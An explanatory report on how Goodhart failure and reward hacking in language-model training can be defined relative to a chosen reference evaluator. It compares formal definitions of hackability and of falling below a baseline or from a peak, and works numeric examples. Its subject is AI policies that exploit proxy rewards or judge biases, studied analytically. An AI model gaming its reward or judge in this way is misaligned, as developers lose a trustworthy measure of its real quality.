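# Defining Goodhart failure relative to a chosen reference evaluator

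## What it means to define proxy failure relative to a reference

Goodhart's law holds that a statistic that tracks a goal tends to stop tracking it once people make the statistic their target. The British economist Charles Goodhart proposed the law in 1975 in an article on monetary policy, where he wrote about statistical regularities that collapse under pressure "for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave it its popular general form in 1997 in "Improving ratings", an article on the auditing of British universities. Education researchers and people who train AI systems have since documented many cases.

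Anyone who claims that a statistic has stopped being a good proxy has to compare it with something. Most statements of Goodhart's law compare it with the true objective, meaning what people actually wanted. Some researchers instead pick a reference, such as a second exam, a stronger AI model or a panel of judges, and claim only that the statistic and the reference no longer agree, not that the reference is correct. Researchers taking either approach often collect the same data, but those who use a reference draw a weaker conclusion from it.

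### Inflated exam scores

In the 1990s, for example, Texas pupils made very large gains in mathematics and reading on the state's high-stakes test, the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared those gains with the state's results on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a broad national test that teachers rarely prepare pupils for. Texas fourth-graders improved more on the NAEP mathematics test than fourth-graders nationally, but less than they did on the state test.

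Scores on a state test can rise more than scores on the reference because teachers learn the patterns in its questions. *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems* (Koretz and Béguin, 2010) cites a Massachusetts preparation book that says questions on the Pythagorean theorem generally have whole-number answers and advises pupils to memorize the ratios 3:4:5 and 5:12:13. A pupil who follows the advice will score higher without knowing much more geometry.

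Koretz and Béguin define score inflation as a rise in scores larger than the improvement in mastery of the subject would warrant. This definition is realist because it refers to how much the pupils know, which nobody observes directly. Jacob (2007), in *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement*, describes inflation as gains on high-stakes exams outpacing gains on low-stakes ones. His description refers only to test scores, so it works as a relativized definition, with the low-stakes test as the reference.

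In practice, researchers look at the same evidence under either definition. Koretz and Béguin report that most studies of inflation have compared a high-stakes test with a lower-stakes "audit" test such as NAEP. They also list reasons to distrust the comparison, including that the audit test may not cover quite the right material and that pupils may not try hard on a test without consequences. Under their definition, these are reasons to doubt that inflation occurred at all. Under Jacob's wording, the gap between the tests is itself inflation, and the doubts concern its cause. Jacob found that differences in skills and format between the two Texas tests accounted for the gap among fourth-graders but not for the trend among eighth-graders.

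### Goal, measure and reference

Formal versions of Goodhart's law specify a proxy, something that optimizes it, a starting point, and a function to compare the proxy with. The usual notation comes from Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. They imagine a regulator who chooses among the possible states of a system. G(s) is the value of state s to the regulator, and M(s) is its measured value. The regulator does not know G well enough to act on it, so she sets a threshold c and permits only the states where M(s) is at least c. Raising c increases the optimization pressure. They say a Goodhart effect occurs when the statistical relationship between the goal G and the proxy M collapses under optimization.

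In Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest model, M equals G plus random noise. A state whose M clears a high threshold probably has a high G, but it probably also had lucky noise, so its G will tend to fall short of its M. They call this the regressional variant and hold that it affects every inexact metric. They distinguish three other variants. In the extremal variant, selection pushes the system into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. In the causal variant, the regulator's own intervention breaks the link between measure and goal. In the adversarial variant, another agent with different aims breaks that link.

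Manheim and Garrabrant define G as the "true goal" of the regulator. Here "true" refers only to what this regulator wants, not to what is good in an absolute sense, but the definition still assumes that there is one right function for M to miss. The noise model does not use this assumption. If M equals any function R plus independent noise, R will fall short of M at high thresholds in the same way, whether or not R is anybody's goal.

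A relativized definition replaces G with a named reference R, so "failure" becomes short for "failure relative to R". In one version, optimizing M has failed relative to R if the new policy's outputs have a higher average M and a lower average R than the baseline policy's. A weaker version requires only that average M rise by more than average R. The Texas results fit only the weaker version, because scores rose on both tests. Applying the weaker version requires M and R to share a scale, which high-stakes and audit tests generally do not, while applying the stronger one requires knowing only whether each average rose or fell.

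A realist can write the same inequalities with the true objective in place of R, so readers cannot tell from the formula alone which kind of definition an author is using. That depends on what the author claims about the function the proxy is compared with.

### Proxies in the training of language models

A language model turns each prompt into a probability distribution over possible outputs, which makes it a policy in the sense used here. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) describes the standard way of changing that distribution. Training on large amounts of text produces the baseline policy. People then choose the output they prefer from each pair, and developers use these choices to train a reward model, which gives any output a numerical score. Finally, developers use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that it produces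 high-scoring outputs more often.

Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the baseline. They look for the policy π that maximizes

average proxy score under π − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π₀ is the baseline policy and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution departs from another. The number λ sets the price of departure. The solution multiplies the baseline probability of each output z by exp(M(z)/λ) and rescales the results so that they sum to one. With a large λ little changes. As λ approaches zero, nearly all the probability moves to whichever output has the highest proxy score, however rare it was at the start. Developers can also leave the model alone, draw many outputs from it and keep the one with the best score, a procedure called best-of-n sampling.

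Many developers now use a judge as the proxy instead of a reward model. The judge is a second language model prompted to grade the first model's outputs, often with a rubric for each prompt. It marks each criterion as met or unmet, and in the simplest scheme the score is the weighted share of criteria met. Judges have their own biases, for instance toward long answers, and training can exploit them, which researchers call reward hacking.

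### How current papers name the comparison function

The realist wording remains common. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) defines reward hacking as poor performance on the "true reward function". *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) also refers to a true reward, and adds the condition that the proxy must correlate with it on the baseline policy's behavior. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as the sum of the true reward, a bias term and noise, which is close to Manheim and Garrabrant's equation with one extra term.

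Other recent work makes a smaller claim. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, train a model against one judge and evaluate it with a panel of three stronger judges, which they treat as "a stronger reference, not ground truth". *Rubric Dropout* (2026) measures reward hacking by the gap between the training judge's score and that of a stronger "gold" judge, and also cautions that the gold judge is not ground truth. But it describes the gold score as the best available estimate of true quality, which assumes that there is a true quality to estimate, so it falls somewhere between the two positions.

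"True", "gold", "oracle" and "reference" all label what the proxy is compared against. They suggest different degrees of authority, but the label is a poor guide to what the reference actually is. The "oracle" judge in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is an ordinary AI model, Qwen3-VL-235B, used only for evaluation and not for training. *RubricArmor* (2026) defines reward hacking by a fall in the true objective, then in the next sentence describes a fall in a gold reward model's score, without commenting on the change.

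### One change, two references

An example shows what depends on the choice of reference. Suppose a model has only three possible outputs for some prompt. The probabilities, proxy scores and reference A scores below come from an example by Gans, who calls the A scores "true acceptabilities". This report adds reference B for illustration.

| | Baseline probability | Proxy | Reference A | Reference B |
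|---|---|---|---|---|
| First output | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Second output | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Third output | 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Average under the baseline policy | | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Average with all probability on the third output | | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.90 |

The third output is rare, but it has the highest proxy score, so strong optimization ends up selecting it. With a hundred draws from the baseline, best-of-n sampling selects it about 87 percent of the time, which is how often it appears at least once. Moving all the probability to it raises the average proxy score from about 0.55 to 0.64. This is a Goodhart failure relative to A, whose average score drops from about 0.74 to 0.4, but a success relative to B, whose average score rises from about 0.66 to 0.9.

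Optimization at first improves the average score under both references. Under Gans's formula, a moderate amount (λ = 0.04) shifts probability mostly from the second output to the first, raising the average A score to about 0.86 and the average B score to 0.71. With more optimization, the A average falls to 0.78 at λ = 0.01 and to 0.55 at λ = 0.005, well below where it started. The B average keeps rising because B ranks the three outputs in the same order as the proxy.

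Testing the proxy against each reference before training, on ordinary outputs from the baseline policy, would not reveal a problem or help in choosing between the references. Under the baseline probabilities, the proxy's correlation is about 0.88 with A and about 0.91 with B. The output on which A and B differ most accounts for only one draw in fifty.

Gans explains the third output's high score by building the proxy as a weighted sum of acceptability and a "spurious" feature, which the third output has to the highest degree. The explanation is sound if the A scores are the true ones, as Gans stipulates. Without that stipulation, there is no basis for calling the feature "spurious". The prompt might be a medical question, and the third output a long answer covering every possibility, which A penalizes for its length and B rewards for its completeness. A supporter of B would say that the proxy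 was rewarding a merit to which A gives too little weight. Real training runs can produce a similar split. In an experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, judges who graded with a rubric preferred the trained model, while judges who graded without one preferred the model from before training.

Both verdicts in the table are correct. "Optimizing the proxy failed relative to A" and "optimizing the proxy succeeded relative to B" do not contradict each other, because they use different evaluators. But a developer who has to decide whether to release the optimized model cannot act on both. She needs to know what, if anything, makes A's verdict matter more than B's. A separate question is whether a researcher who reports only that the proxy failed relative to A must also explain this, or can leave it to whoever uses the result.

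## Formal definitions and where a claim of truth enters them

Several research groups have defined proxy failure precisely enough to prove theorems about it. Nearly all of them call the comparison function the "true reward", so their definitions are realist as written. But if a proof uses only the numbers that function assigns, the theorem also holds when the numbers come from a panel of judges or a second exam. This is easy to check in the three-output example, where either A or B can serve as the true reward.

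Below, M(π) is the average proxy score of the outputs that policy π produces, and R(π) is their average reference score.

### Hackable pairs

Skalse and colleagues define hackability as a relation between two reward functions. M and R are hackable over a set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

M(π) < M(π′) and R(π) > R(π′).

In words, some change of policy from π to π′ raises M and lowers R. If the set contains no such pair of policies, M and R are unhackable. A change that raises one function and leaves the other unchanged does not count.

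The relation is symmetric, because going back from π′ to π raises R and lowers M. The definition does not identify either function as the true one. In the three-output example, switching from always giving the first output to always giving the third raises the proxy from 0.62 to 0.64 and lowers A from 0.9 to 0.4. A developer who had optimized A and adopted the proxy as her reference would find a small failure, because the reverse switch raises A and lowers the proxy by 0.02.

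Skalse and colleagues call the symmetry counter-intuitive because their aim was to study how a proxy departs from a true reward. They also see it as the main reason their definition may be too strict. For example, an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to find a solution to climate change, but if such behavior is possible and has a low proxy reward and a high true reward, the two reward functions count as hackable. They suggest weighting disagreements between the functions by how likely they are to arise during training. That would distinguish the function developers optimize from the one they compare it with, but any function could still serve as the comparison.

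The paper also defines an asymmetric relation called simplification. One function simplifies another if it ties some policies that the other ranks differently, but never reverses the other's rankings or breaks its ties. The asymmetry is in how finely the functions distinguish between policies, not in which one is correct.

### Fixed outputs and mixtures

Whether a pair is hackable depends heavily on which policies are in the set. Suppose first that a model must always give the same output for the prompt, so there are only three policies. The proxy and B rank the outputs in the same order, so they are unhackable. A ranks the first output above the third, so the proxy and A are hackable.

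Language models sample their outputs, however, and this changes the result for B. A model that gives the second output 40 percent of the time and the third 60 percent averages 0.576 on the proxy and 0.78 on B. Switching from this mixture to the first output raises the proxy to 0.62 but lowers B to 0.70, so the proxy and B are hackable when the set includes mixtures.

The reversal happens because the two functions space the outputs differently. The first output lies seven-eighths of the way up from the second output to the third on the proxy, but only a third of the way up on B. Any mixture of the second and third outputs that gives the third a probability between one-third and seven-eighths therefore scores below the first output on the proxy and above it on B. The two fractions would have to be equal to rule out every such mixture, and B would then be the same function as the proxy with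 a different unit and zero point.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds generally. In any environment with finitely many states and actions, two functions that are unhackable over all stochastic policies must rank those policies identically, unless one of the functions gives every policy the same score. The proof uses the fact that a policy's average score is a linear function of how often the policy takes each action in each state, so policies that tie on a function lie on a flat surface. If two functions have different surfaces through the same policy, some nearby policy lies above one surface and below the other, and moving to it raises one function and lowers the other. Skalse and colleagues conclude that policies tied on one function are tied on the other, and they obtain the converse "by symmetry". They could not take that step if the proof relied on one of the functions being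 the true one.

The theorem still holds if the set is narrowed to policies with nearly the best proxy score, or to policies that are nearly deterministic. It fails for finite sets, where every reward function has at least one unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that follows a fixed list of rooms to clean. If the true reward is one point for each of three rooms, a proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. The two-room proxy would also be hackable if the robot could randomize, because cleaning the attic half the time would score higher than always cleaning the kitchen on the proxy but lower on the true reward.

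If a definition accepts any reference, the theorem makes the label "hackable relative to R" nearly uninformative, because the label applies to almost every R that anyone might name, including references that are hackable relative to each other, as A and B are. Realists have the same problem, since the theorem also applies to the true reward. To report something informative, a researcher has to identify a particular change of policy, such as the one that training produced. Skalse and colleagues themselves warn that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking.

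### Falling below the baseline

Laidlaw and colleagues build such a change into their definition. They use the baseline policy π₀ to exclude functions that were never reasonable proxies, such as −R. Optimizing −R will lower R, but no proxy has failed. They also use π₀ to set a threshold below which a result counts as hacking and not merely as mediocre.

First, M must have a correlation r greater than zero with the true reward R on the baseline policy's behavior. Hacking then occurs when a policy π optimized for M satisfies

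R(π) < R(π₀).

M is hackable if this is true of some policy that maximizes M. In one test case, a traffic simulator, the proxy is average speed and the true reward is shorter total commuting time. In ordinary human driving, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. But the proxy-maximizing policy has autonomous cars block the highway on-ramps, which speeds up traffic on the highway and leaves the cars on the ramps waiting indefinitely.

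In the three-output example, the proxy correlates strongly with both references, so it passes the first test with either. Fully optimizing the proxy then takes A below its baseline average but raises B, so it counts as hacking only when A is the reference.

Unlike hackability in the earlier sense, this relation is not symmetric. Optimizing the proxy hacks A. A developer who optimized A instead would always give the first output, which scores 0.62 on the proxy, above the baseline average of 0.55, so this would not hack the proxy. Which role each function has in the definition depends only on which one the developer optimized.

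Using a different comparison point can change whether a result counts as a failure. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, call a proxy misspecified if the policy that maximizes it scores lower on the true reward than the best possible policy. Suppose a developer optimizes A and uses B as the reference. The first output scores 0.70 on B, above the baseline's 0.66 but below the best possible score of 0.90. A is then a misspecified proxy for B, but optimizing it is not hacking in the sense of Laidlaw and colleagues.

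### A bound on how far the reference can fall

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a limit on the damage. Let g_M be the change in the average proxy score from π₀ to π, divided by the standard deviation of proxy scores under the baseline. Let g_R be the same quantity for the reference. The chi-squared divergence

χ² = Σ (π(z) − π₀(z))² / π₀(z)

measures how far the new policy has moved, with a heavy penalty for outputs z that the baseline rarely produces. The theorem is that

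g_R ≥ (g_M − √((1 − r²) χ²)) / r,

provided that π never produces an output that π₀ never produces.

The proof is short. Rescale both functions to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the baseline, and call them m and s. Let D = m − r·s, which is the part of the proxy that the reference does not predict. Under the baseline, D has mean 0 and variance 1 + r² − 2r·r = 1 − r². Under the new policy, its average is g_M − r·g_R. Because the baseline average is zero, the new average also equals the sum of D(z)(π(z) − π₀(z)) over all outputs. Multiply and divide each term by √π₀(z), and apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits a sum of products by the sizes of the two lists of factors. The result is

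g_M − r·g_R ≤ √(1 − r²) · √χ²,

and rearranging gives the bound. For tasks with many steps, the same argument works with the frequencies of states and actions in place of output probabilities.

If all the probability moves to the third output, χ² is 1/0.02 − 1 = 49, whose square root is 7. The proxy gains 1.25 standard deviations. For reference A, r is 0.878 and √(1 − r²) is 0.478, so the lower bound on the change in A is (1.25 − 3.35)/0.878, or about −2.4 standard deviations. The actual change is about −2.2. In the original units, A falls to 0.40, and by the theorem it cannot fall below about 0.37. The bound is nearly tight because A disagrees with the proxy mainly about the third output, the only one whose probability rose.

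For B the bound is about −1.9 standard deviations, while the actual change is +4.0. The theorem holds for B but is not very useful, because it gives the same bound for all references with the same correlation, however they score the rare outputs.

With less optimization, this generality is useful. At λ = 0.04, the moderate amount in the earlier example, χ² is about 0.88. The bound then guarantees a gain of at least 0.55 standard deviations on A and 0.59 on B, and the actual gains are 0.76 and 0.90. Any reference whose correlation with the proxy under the baseline exceeds about 0.14 must improve, so a developer who cannot decide between A and B can optimize this far without deciding. If she optimizes all the way to the third output, the guarantee covers only references with a correlation above about 0.98.

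She does need to know r. If the reference is a named judge, she can measure r by having the judge score a sample from the baseline. If the reference is an unobserved true reward, she has to assume a value for r or estimate it from something else. Even a measurement can mislead her, because a sample of twenty outputs has about a two-thirds chance of missing the third output, and the proxy correlates perfectly with both A and B on the other two. If she put r = 1 into the formula, she would conclude that A must gain as much as the proxy does.

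Laidlaw and colleagues tested penalties based on the theorem in five simulated settings. In the language-model setting, a small reward model served as the proxy and a larger one as the "true" reward. The baseline policy averaged 16.37 on the larger model. Optimizing the proxy without a penalty lowered this to 9.16, while a chi-squared penalty raised it to 16.94 and the usual KL penalty to 16.81. The last two figures are close given the variation between training runs. Both also come from the best penalty strength of each kind, which the researchers could identify only because they had the reference scores.

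They did not train a model directly on the larger reward model for comparison, because they found that enough optimization could hack it too. So they used a function as the true reward that they did not consider true. Their measurements are still valid relative to that function, and the theorem applies to it unchanged.

### Falling from a peak

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, compare the end of optimization with its best moment. They rescale the proxy and the true reward so that the worst policy averages 0 and the best averages 1. Then they optimize the proxy with increasing pressure and record the true reward at each level. The size of the Goodhart effect is

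(highest R(π) along the way) − (R(π) at maximum pressure).

They write the subtraction in the opposite order but report drops as positive numbers.

In the three-output example, A falls from a peak of about 0.86 to 0.40, a drop of 0.92 after rescaling. B rises throughout, so its drop is zero. This definition gives the same result as the baseline definition at full optimization, but the two can differ at earlier stopping points. For example, at λ = 0.01, A is below its peak but still above the baseline.

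The starting point also matters. Karwowski and colleagues begin from a policy that chooses uniformly at random, which here means giving each of the three outputs a third of the time. From that baseline, A starts at an average of 0.63 and falls from the outset. The formula still gives a drop of 0.47, but Laidlaw and colleagues would not count M as a proxy for A with this baseline, because the correlation between them is exactly zero.

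Karwowski and colleagues explain such drops by treating policies as points in a geometric shape with flat sides and reward functions as directions across it. Optimization moves in the proxy's direction until it reaches a side, then slides along that side in whatever direction still raises the proxy, which may lower the true reward. In the three-output example, the policies form a triangle with one output at each corner, and the baseline lies close to the edge between the first and second outputs. Optimization first moves toward the corner for the first output, which raises both the proxy and A. It then moves toward the corner for the third output, which raises the proxy by another 0.02 and lowers A by 0.5.

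They measure the distance between two reward functions by the angle between these directions. The proxy is about 34 degrees from B and exactly 90 degrees from A. The correlations of 0.91 and 0.88 barely showed this difference, because correlation weights each output by how often the baseline produces it, while the angle weights all three outputs equally. The angle is more informative here, but it requires scores for outputs a developer may never have seen.

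If the true reward lies within a known angle θ of the proxy, developers can avoid any drop in true reward by stopping early, once the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times its largest possible value. The guarantee covers every reward function within that angle, so developers don't need to know which one is true. In the experiments, early stopping prevented every drop but gave up between 10 and 44 percent of the attainable reward on average, depending on the environment.

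Karwowski and colleagues ran experiments in small simulated environments such as grids and decision trees. In each environment, they drew two reward functions at random from the same distribution, labeled one of them true, and made proxies by blending the two. They could have swapped the labels without changing the kind of experiment. Without early stopping, optimizing the proxy eventually lowered the reward labeled true in 19.3 percent of the experiments. This figure indicates how often randomly drawn functions diverge under optimization, and it depends on how they were drawn.

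### Subtracting one score from the other

The simplest measure is the difference between the two scores. A survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, defines the "proxy gap" for a prompt x and output y as

Δ(x, y) = r*(x, y) − r̃(x, y),

where r* is the true, unobserved objective and r̃ is the proxy. They say hacking occurs when optimization systematically moves probability to outputs that maximize r̃ while degrading r*. Only the gap needs a common scale: the two scores must share a unit and a zero point, and the survey does not specify either.

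In the three-output example, B exceeds the proxy by 0.10 on average under the baseline and by 0.26 after full optimization, so the proxy seems to have become too pessimistic. Multiplying all the proxy scores by ten doesn't change the ranking of policies. But the average of B minus the proxy now goes from −4.86 to −5.50, so the proxy appears to have become more optimistic relative to B.

Reward models make the problem worse. The formula developers commonly use to fit them predicts people's choices using only the difference between two scores. Adding 100 to every reward model score would leave the predictions unchanged but shift every gap between those scores and the reference evaluator's by 100.

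Researchers have to choose how to construct a common scale. Laidlaw and colleagues divide by standard deviations under the baseline, while Karwowski and colleagues use the best and worst policies. The choice affects the weaker kind of failure, in which the proxy merely rises by more than the reference. At λ = 0.04, A gains more than the proxy in the original units (0.12 against 0.07) but less in standard deviations (0.76 against 0.93), so the failure occurs only on the second scale.

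### What the definitions leave open

None of these definitions gives a verdict until someone has chosen a reference. Most require other choices too, as the table shows.

| Definition | Choices besides the proxy | Verdict relative to A | Verdict relative to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackable pair (Skalse and colleagues) | Reference, set of policies | Hackable | Unhackable with fixed outputs, hackable with mixtures |
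| Fall below baseline (Laidlaw and colleagues) | Reference, baseline policy | Hacking | No hacking |
| Shortfall from the best policy (Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues) | Reference, set of policies | Misspecified | Not misspecified |
| Fall from a peak (Karwowski and colleagues) | Reference, starting policy, method of optimization; a scale for the size of the drop | Drop of 0.92 | No drop |
| Score gap (Wang and colleagues) | Reference, common scale | From 0.19 to −0.24 | From 0.10 to 0.26 |

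The proofs of the hackability theorem, the chi-squared bound and the early-stopping rule rely on average scores being linear in a policy's behavior and on an assumption about how closely the proxy and the reference agree. They don't require the reference to be true. A claim of truth enters when someone applies a theorem and says that the reference is what people actually want. Claiming that a proxy agrees with the true reward then requires evidence about the true reward, whereas a developer can test whether a proxy agrees with a named judge.

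One definition does depend on whose preferences the reference represents. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, object that comparing an AI agent with the best possible policy cannot distinguish a disappointing result from a harmful one. They use two other comparison points. The baseline value V₀ is what the world would be worth to the agent's designer if nobody deployed the agent. The orthogonal value V⊥ is what it would be worth if events followed a very simple pattern unrelated to the designer's preferences. For a number η between 0 and 1, performance V is η-catastrophic if

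V ≤ η·V⊥ + (1 − η)·V₀.

At η = 1, the agent has undone the whole advantage of the existing world over an unrelated one.

The definition makes sense only if V₀ is greater than V⊥. Marklund and colleagues expect this because people have long changed the world to suit their preferences, and because evolution has fitted those preferences to the world. An arbitrary scoring function has no such history, so the existing world might score no better on it than a random one. Their argument requires only that the world already reflects the designer's preferences, not that those preferences are correct. A chosen reference could also meet that condition if it gave high scores to the things people have built and maintained.

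## How much a reference must settle for failure to be well defined

References differ in how much they settle. Some give every outcome a number, some only rank outcomes, and some only pick out the best ones. In *Against Proxy Optimization* (forthcoming in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*), the philosopher Sven Neth works out how little a reference must settle to show that optimizing a proxy does harm. He starts from a model by two computer scientists at Berkeley.

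### A proxy that leaves features out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes a state of the world as a list of numbers, one for each feature a person cares about. Each feature has a lower bound. A cost function C represents scarcity. A state s is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, and raising any feature raises the cost. The person's utility rises with every feature. An AI agent maximizes a proxy that depends on only some of the features and rises with each of those.

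Their illustration is a recommender system with four features: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy, partly because community well-being is extremely hard to measure. If the proxy is the sum of those two and no feature can fall below zero, the system ends with revenue and engagement at about 7.1 each and the other two at zero, for a utility of about 14.1. The best feasible state has all four at 5, for a utility of 20.

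When the agent settles on a state that maximizes the proxy, every omitted feature is at its lower bound. Suppose diversity were still above its minimum. Lowering it slightly would reduce the cost without changing the proxy, which does not depend on diversity. Because cost changes continuously, the agent could then increase ad revenue at least a tiny amount without raising the cost above its original level. That would raise the proxy, so the original state could not have maximized it. The same argument applies to every other omitted feature.

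This proof uses the proxy and the cost function but not the person's utility. Neth notes that it works even if utility does not rise with every feature. Because the proof assumes nothing about value, it leaves open that the omitted features are worthless, so it cannot show that anything bad has happened.

The proof assumes that every feature draws on the same resource and that the agent can trade any feature for any other, but in practice the things people care about often rise and fall together. It also assumes that the proxy can always rise further as its features increase. A rubric score stops rising at full marks, so once an answer meets every criterion, the proof does not imply that the qualities missing from the rubric will fall to their minimum.

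### Happiness and beauty

Neth's main example has two features, happiness x and beauty y. Neither can fall below zero, and a state is feasible if

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20.

Utility is x + y, but the proxy is x alone, perhaps because nobody can measure beauty. The best feasible state has x and y both at about 3.32, with a utility of 6.64. Maximizing the proxy instead drives y to zero and x to about 4.25, so utility is also about 4.25.

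Whether this is a loss depends on the starting point. Utility falls from 6 to 4.25 when starting from (3, 3), but rises from 4 to 4.25 when starting from (2, 2).

The model does not specify the route between start and finish. Suppose the agent gives up beauty only when it has to. From (3, 3), it can first raise x to about 3.58 without lowering y, which brings utility to nearly 6.6. After that, each gain in happiness requires giving up more beauty than the last. At (4, 2), utility is back to 6 and further happiness requires giving up four times as much beauty, rising to nineteen times as much at the end of the route.

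From (2, 2), the same procedure raises utility to 6 at (4, 2) and then lowers it to 4.25. This is a Goodhart drop under Karwowski and colleagues' definition, but it isn't hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition because utility ends above the baseline.

The loss in this example also depends on the agent being able to trade beauty freely for happiness. If beauty could never fall below half of happiness, the agent would have to stop at (4, 2), and someone who started at (3, 3) would lose nothing.

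### Three conditions for harm

The argument needs a further premise about utility to get from "the omitted features are at their minimum" to "this is bad". Neth compares three candidates, the first from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell and the other two his own.

Compactness requires that, for every utility level v, the states with utility of at least v and C(s) ≤ 0 form a closed and bounded set when lower bounds on the features are ignored. Roughly, moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that either violates C(s) ≤ 0 or has utility below v. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that Compactness holds exactly when, whatever features the proxy omits and however low v is, optimization eventually pushes utility down to v or lower, provided that an omitted feature has a low enough lower bound. If beauty could fall to −10 in the two-feature example, the agent would give up ten more units of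 beauty to gain about 0.07 units of happiness, and utility would end near −5.7.

Neth objects that the lower bounds may not be low enough. The example satisfies Compactness, yet optimizing from (2, 2) is an improvement, because beauty cannot fall below zero. He also objects that no utility function with a minimum satisfies Compactness. If nothing can score below 0, then every affordable state scores at least 0, and the affordable states extend downward without limit. Neth replaces x + y with 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which puts all values between 0 and 1 and keeps their order. The agent still reaches the same corner, which is still worse than (3, 3), but Compactness fails.

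Minimal Balance requires that at least one omitted feature be above its lower bound in every feasible state with the highest utility. Maximizing the proxy puts every omitted feature at its lower bound, so it cannot lead to a state with the highest utility, though the result may still be better than the starting point.

Actual Balance requires that some omitted feature starts above its lower bound, and that every feasible state with that feature at its lower bound has lower utility than the starting state. Optimization must then end with lower utility than it started with. The condition holds from (3, 3), because no feasible state without beauty has a utility above 4.25, but it fails from (2, 2).

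| Condition | Where optimizing the proxy ends | Changes to the utility function that Neth proves harmless | Start at (3, 3) | Start at (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compactness | Below any chosen level, if lower bounds are low enough | A new unit and zero point | Holds | Holds |
| Minimal Balance | Short of the best state | Any that keep the same best states | Holds | Holds |
| Actual Balance | Below the start | Any that keep the order of states | Holds | Fails |

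Neth uses these harmless changes to measure how much realism about utility each condition requires. Compactness still holds after a positive affine transformation, which changes the unit and zero point, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. Someone can therefore accept Compactness without thinking that one particular set of numbers is correct. Accepting Actual Balance requires believing only in an order of better and worse states. Minimal Balance requires only a set of best states, and the other states need not be ordered.

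Compactness requires somewhat less than its row in the table suggests. It still holds in the example if every utility value is cubed, even though cubing changes the relative spacing of states, which no positive affine transformation can do. The condition fails when a transformation gives the scale a minimum, as Neth's squeezed function does. Actual Balance requires less than a full ranking. Neth remarks that the order need not be complete, and the definition uses only comparisons between the starting state and states in which the chosen feature is at its lower bound.

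### The size of the loss

Neth defines two measures of harm. Ideal proxy loss is the utility of the best feasible state minus the utility of the state that maximizes the proxy. Actual proxy loss uses the starting state instead of the best one. In the example, ideal loss is 6.64 − 4.25, or about 2.4, wherever the agent starts. Actual loss is about 1.75 from (3, 3) and about −0.25, a gain, from (2, 2).

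Ideal loss is the most utility worth giving up to avoid the proxy. If finding and maximizing the true utility function would use up more than 2.4 units of utility, the proxy is the better choice under Neth's comparison. A developer could use the same comparison to decide whether to train against an expensive judge instead of a cheap one, but she would have to convert the expense into points on the judge's scale.

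The scale affects these sizes but not the direction of the change. On Neth's squeezed version of utility, every state keeps its place in the order, but the actual loss from (3, 3) shrinks from 1.75 to about 0.012.

Researchers can rarely compute ideal loss for a real model because they do not know the best feasible policy, but a training run can give them a lower bound. In one *Rubric Dropout* experiment that trained on science prompts and tested on a different set, the stronger judge's score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. The policy at the peak was feasible, so the final policy was at least about 22 points short of the best, relative to that judge. Actual loss is the score before training minus the final score, which is smaller than the drop from the peak if early training raised the score.

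### A reference in place of true utility

Like the earlier theorems, these proofs hold for a reference that nobody claims is true. If a judge's scores satisfy Actual Balance, optimizing the proxy will eventually lower those scores below their starting level. Neth's evidence from outside his model includes a case with such a reference. He cites *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) for curves that rise and then fall, but the falling curve there is the score of a stipulated reward model, and the paper lists any mismatch between its ground-truth labels and what people intend among its limitations.

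Compactness is of little use here. Any judge that grades from 1 to 10, and any rubric that scores from 0 to 100 percent, has a lowest possible score, so Neth's objection to Compactness excludes most references that AI developers use. Such scores can still satisfy either balance condition.

The two-feature example shows how much references can differ while the proxy still fails on all of them. Suppose the reference is w·x + y, where w is the weight on happiness relative to beauty, and the agent starts from (3, 3). For every w below about 2.4, maximizing the proxy lowers the reference score. For w between 2.4 and 19, it raises the score, but not to the highest possible value. For w of 19 or more, the state that maximizes the proxy also maximizes the reference. Two people who set w at 0.5 and 2 disagree about how much happiness matters, but both will find that optimization made things worse.

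The psychologist Fernández-Dols (2024) objects in *On abstract goals' perverse effects on proxies* that people should not classify proxies as failures or successes, because an abstract goal with many meanings usually cannot be translated into a single concrete measure. "A good life" surely has no exact value of w, but if every acceptable reading of the phrase puts w below 2.4, the proxy fails on all of them and nobody has to choose. His objection has more force when acceptable readings lie on both sides of 2.4, because the verdict then depends on which one the evaluator picks. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell do not address this case and leave both uncertainty about preferences and the combination of several people's preferences to future work.

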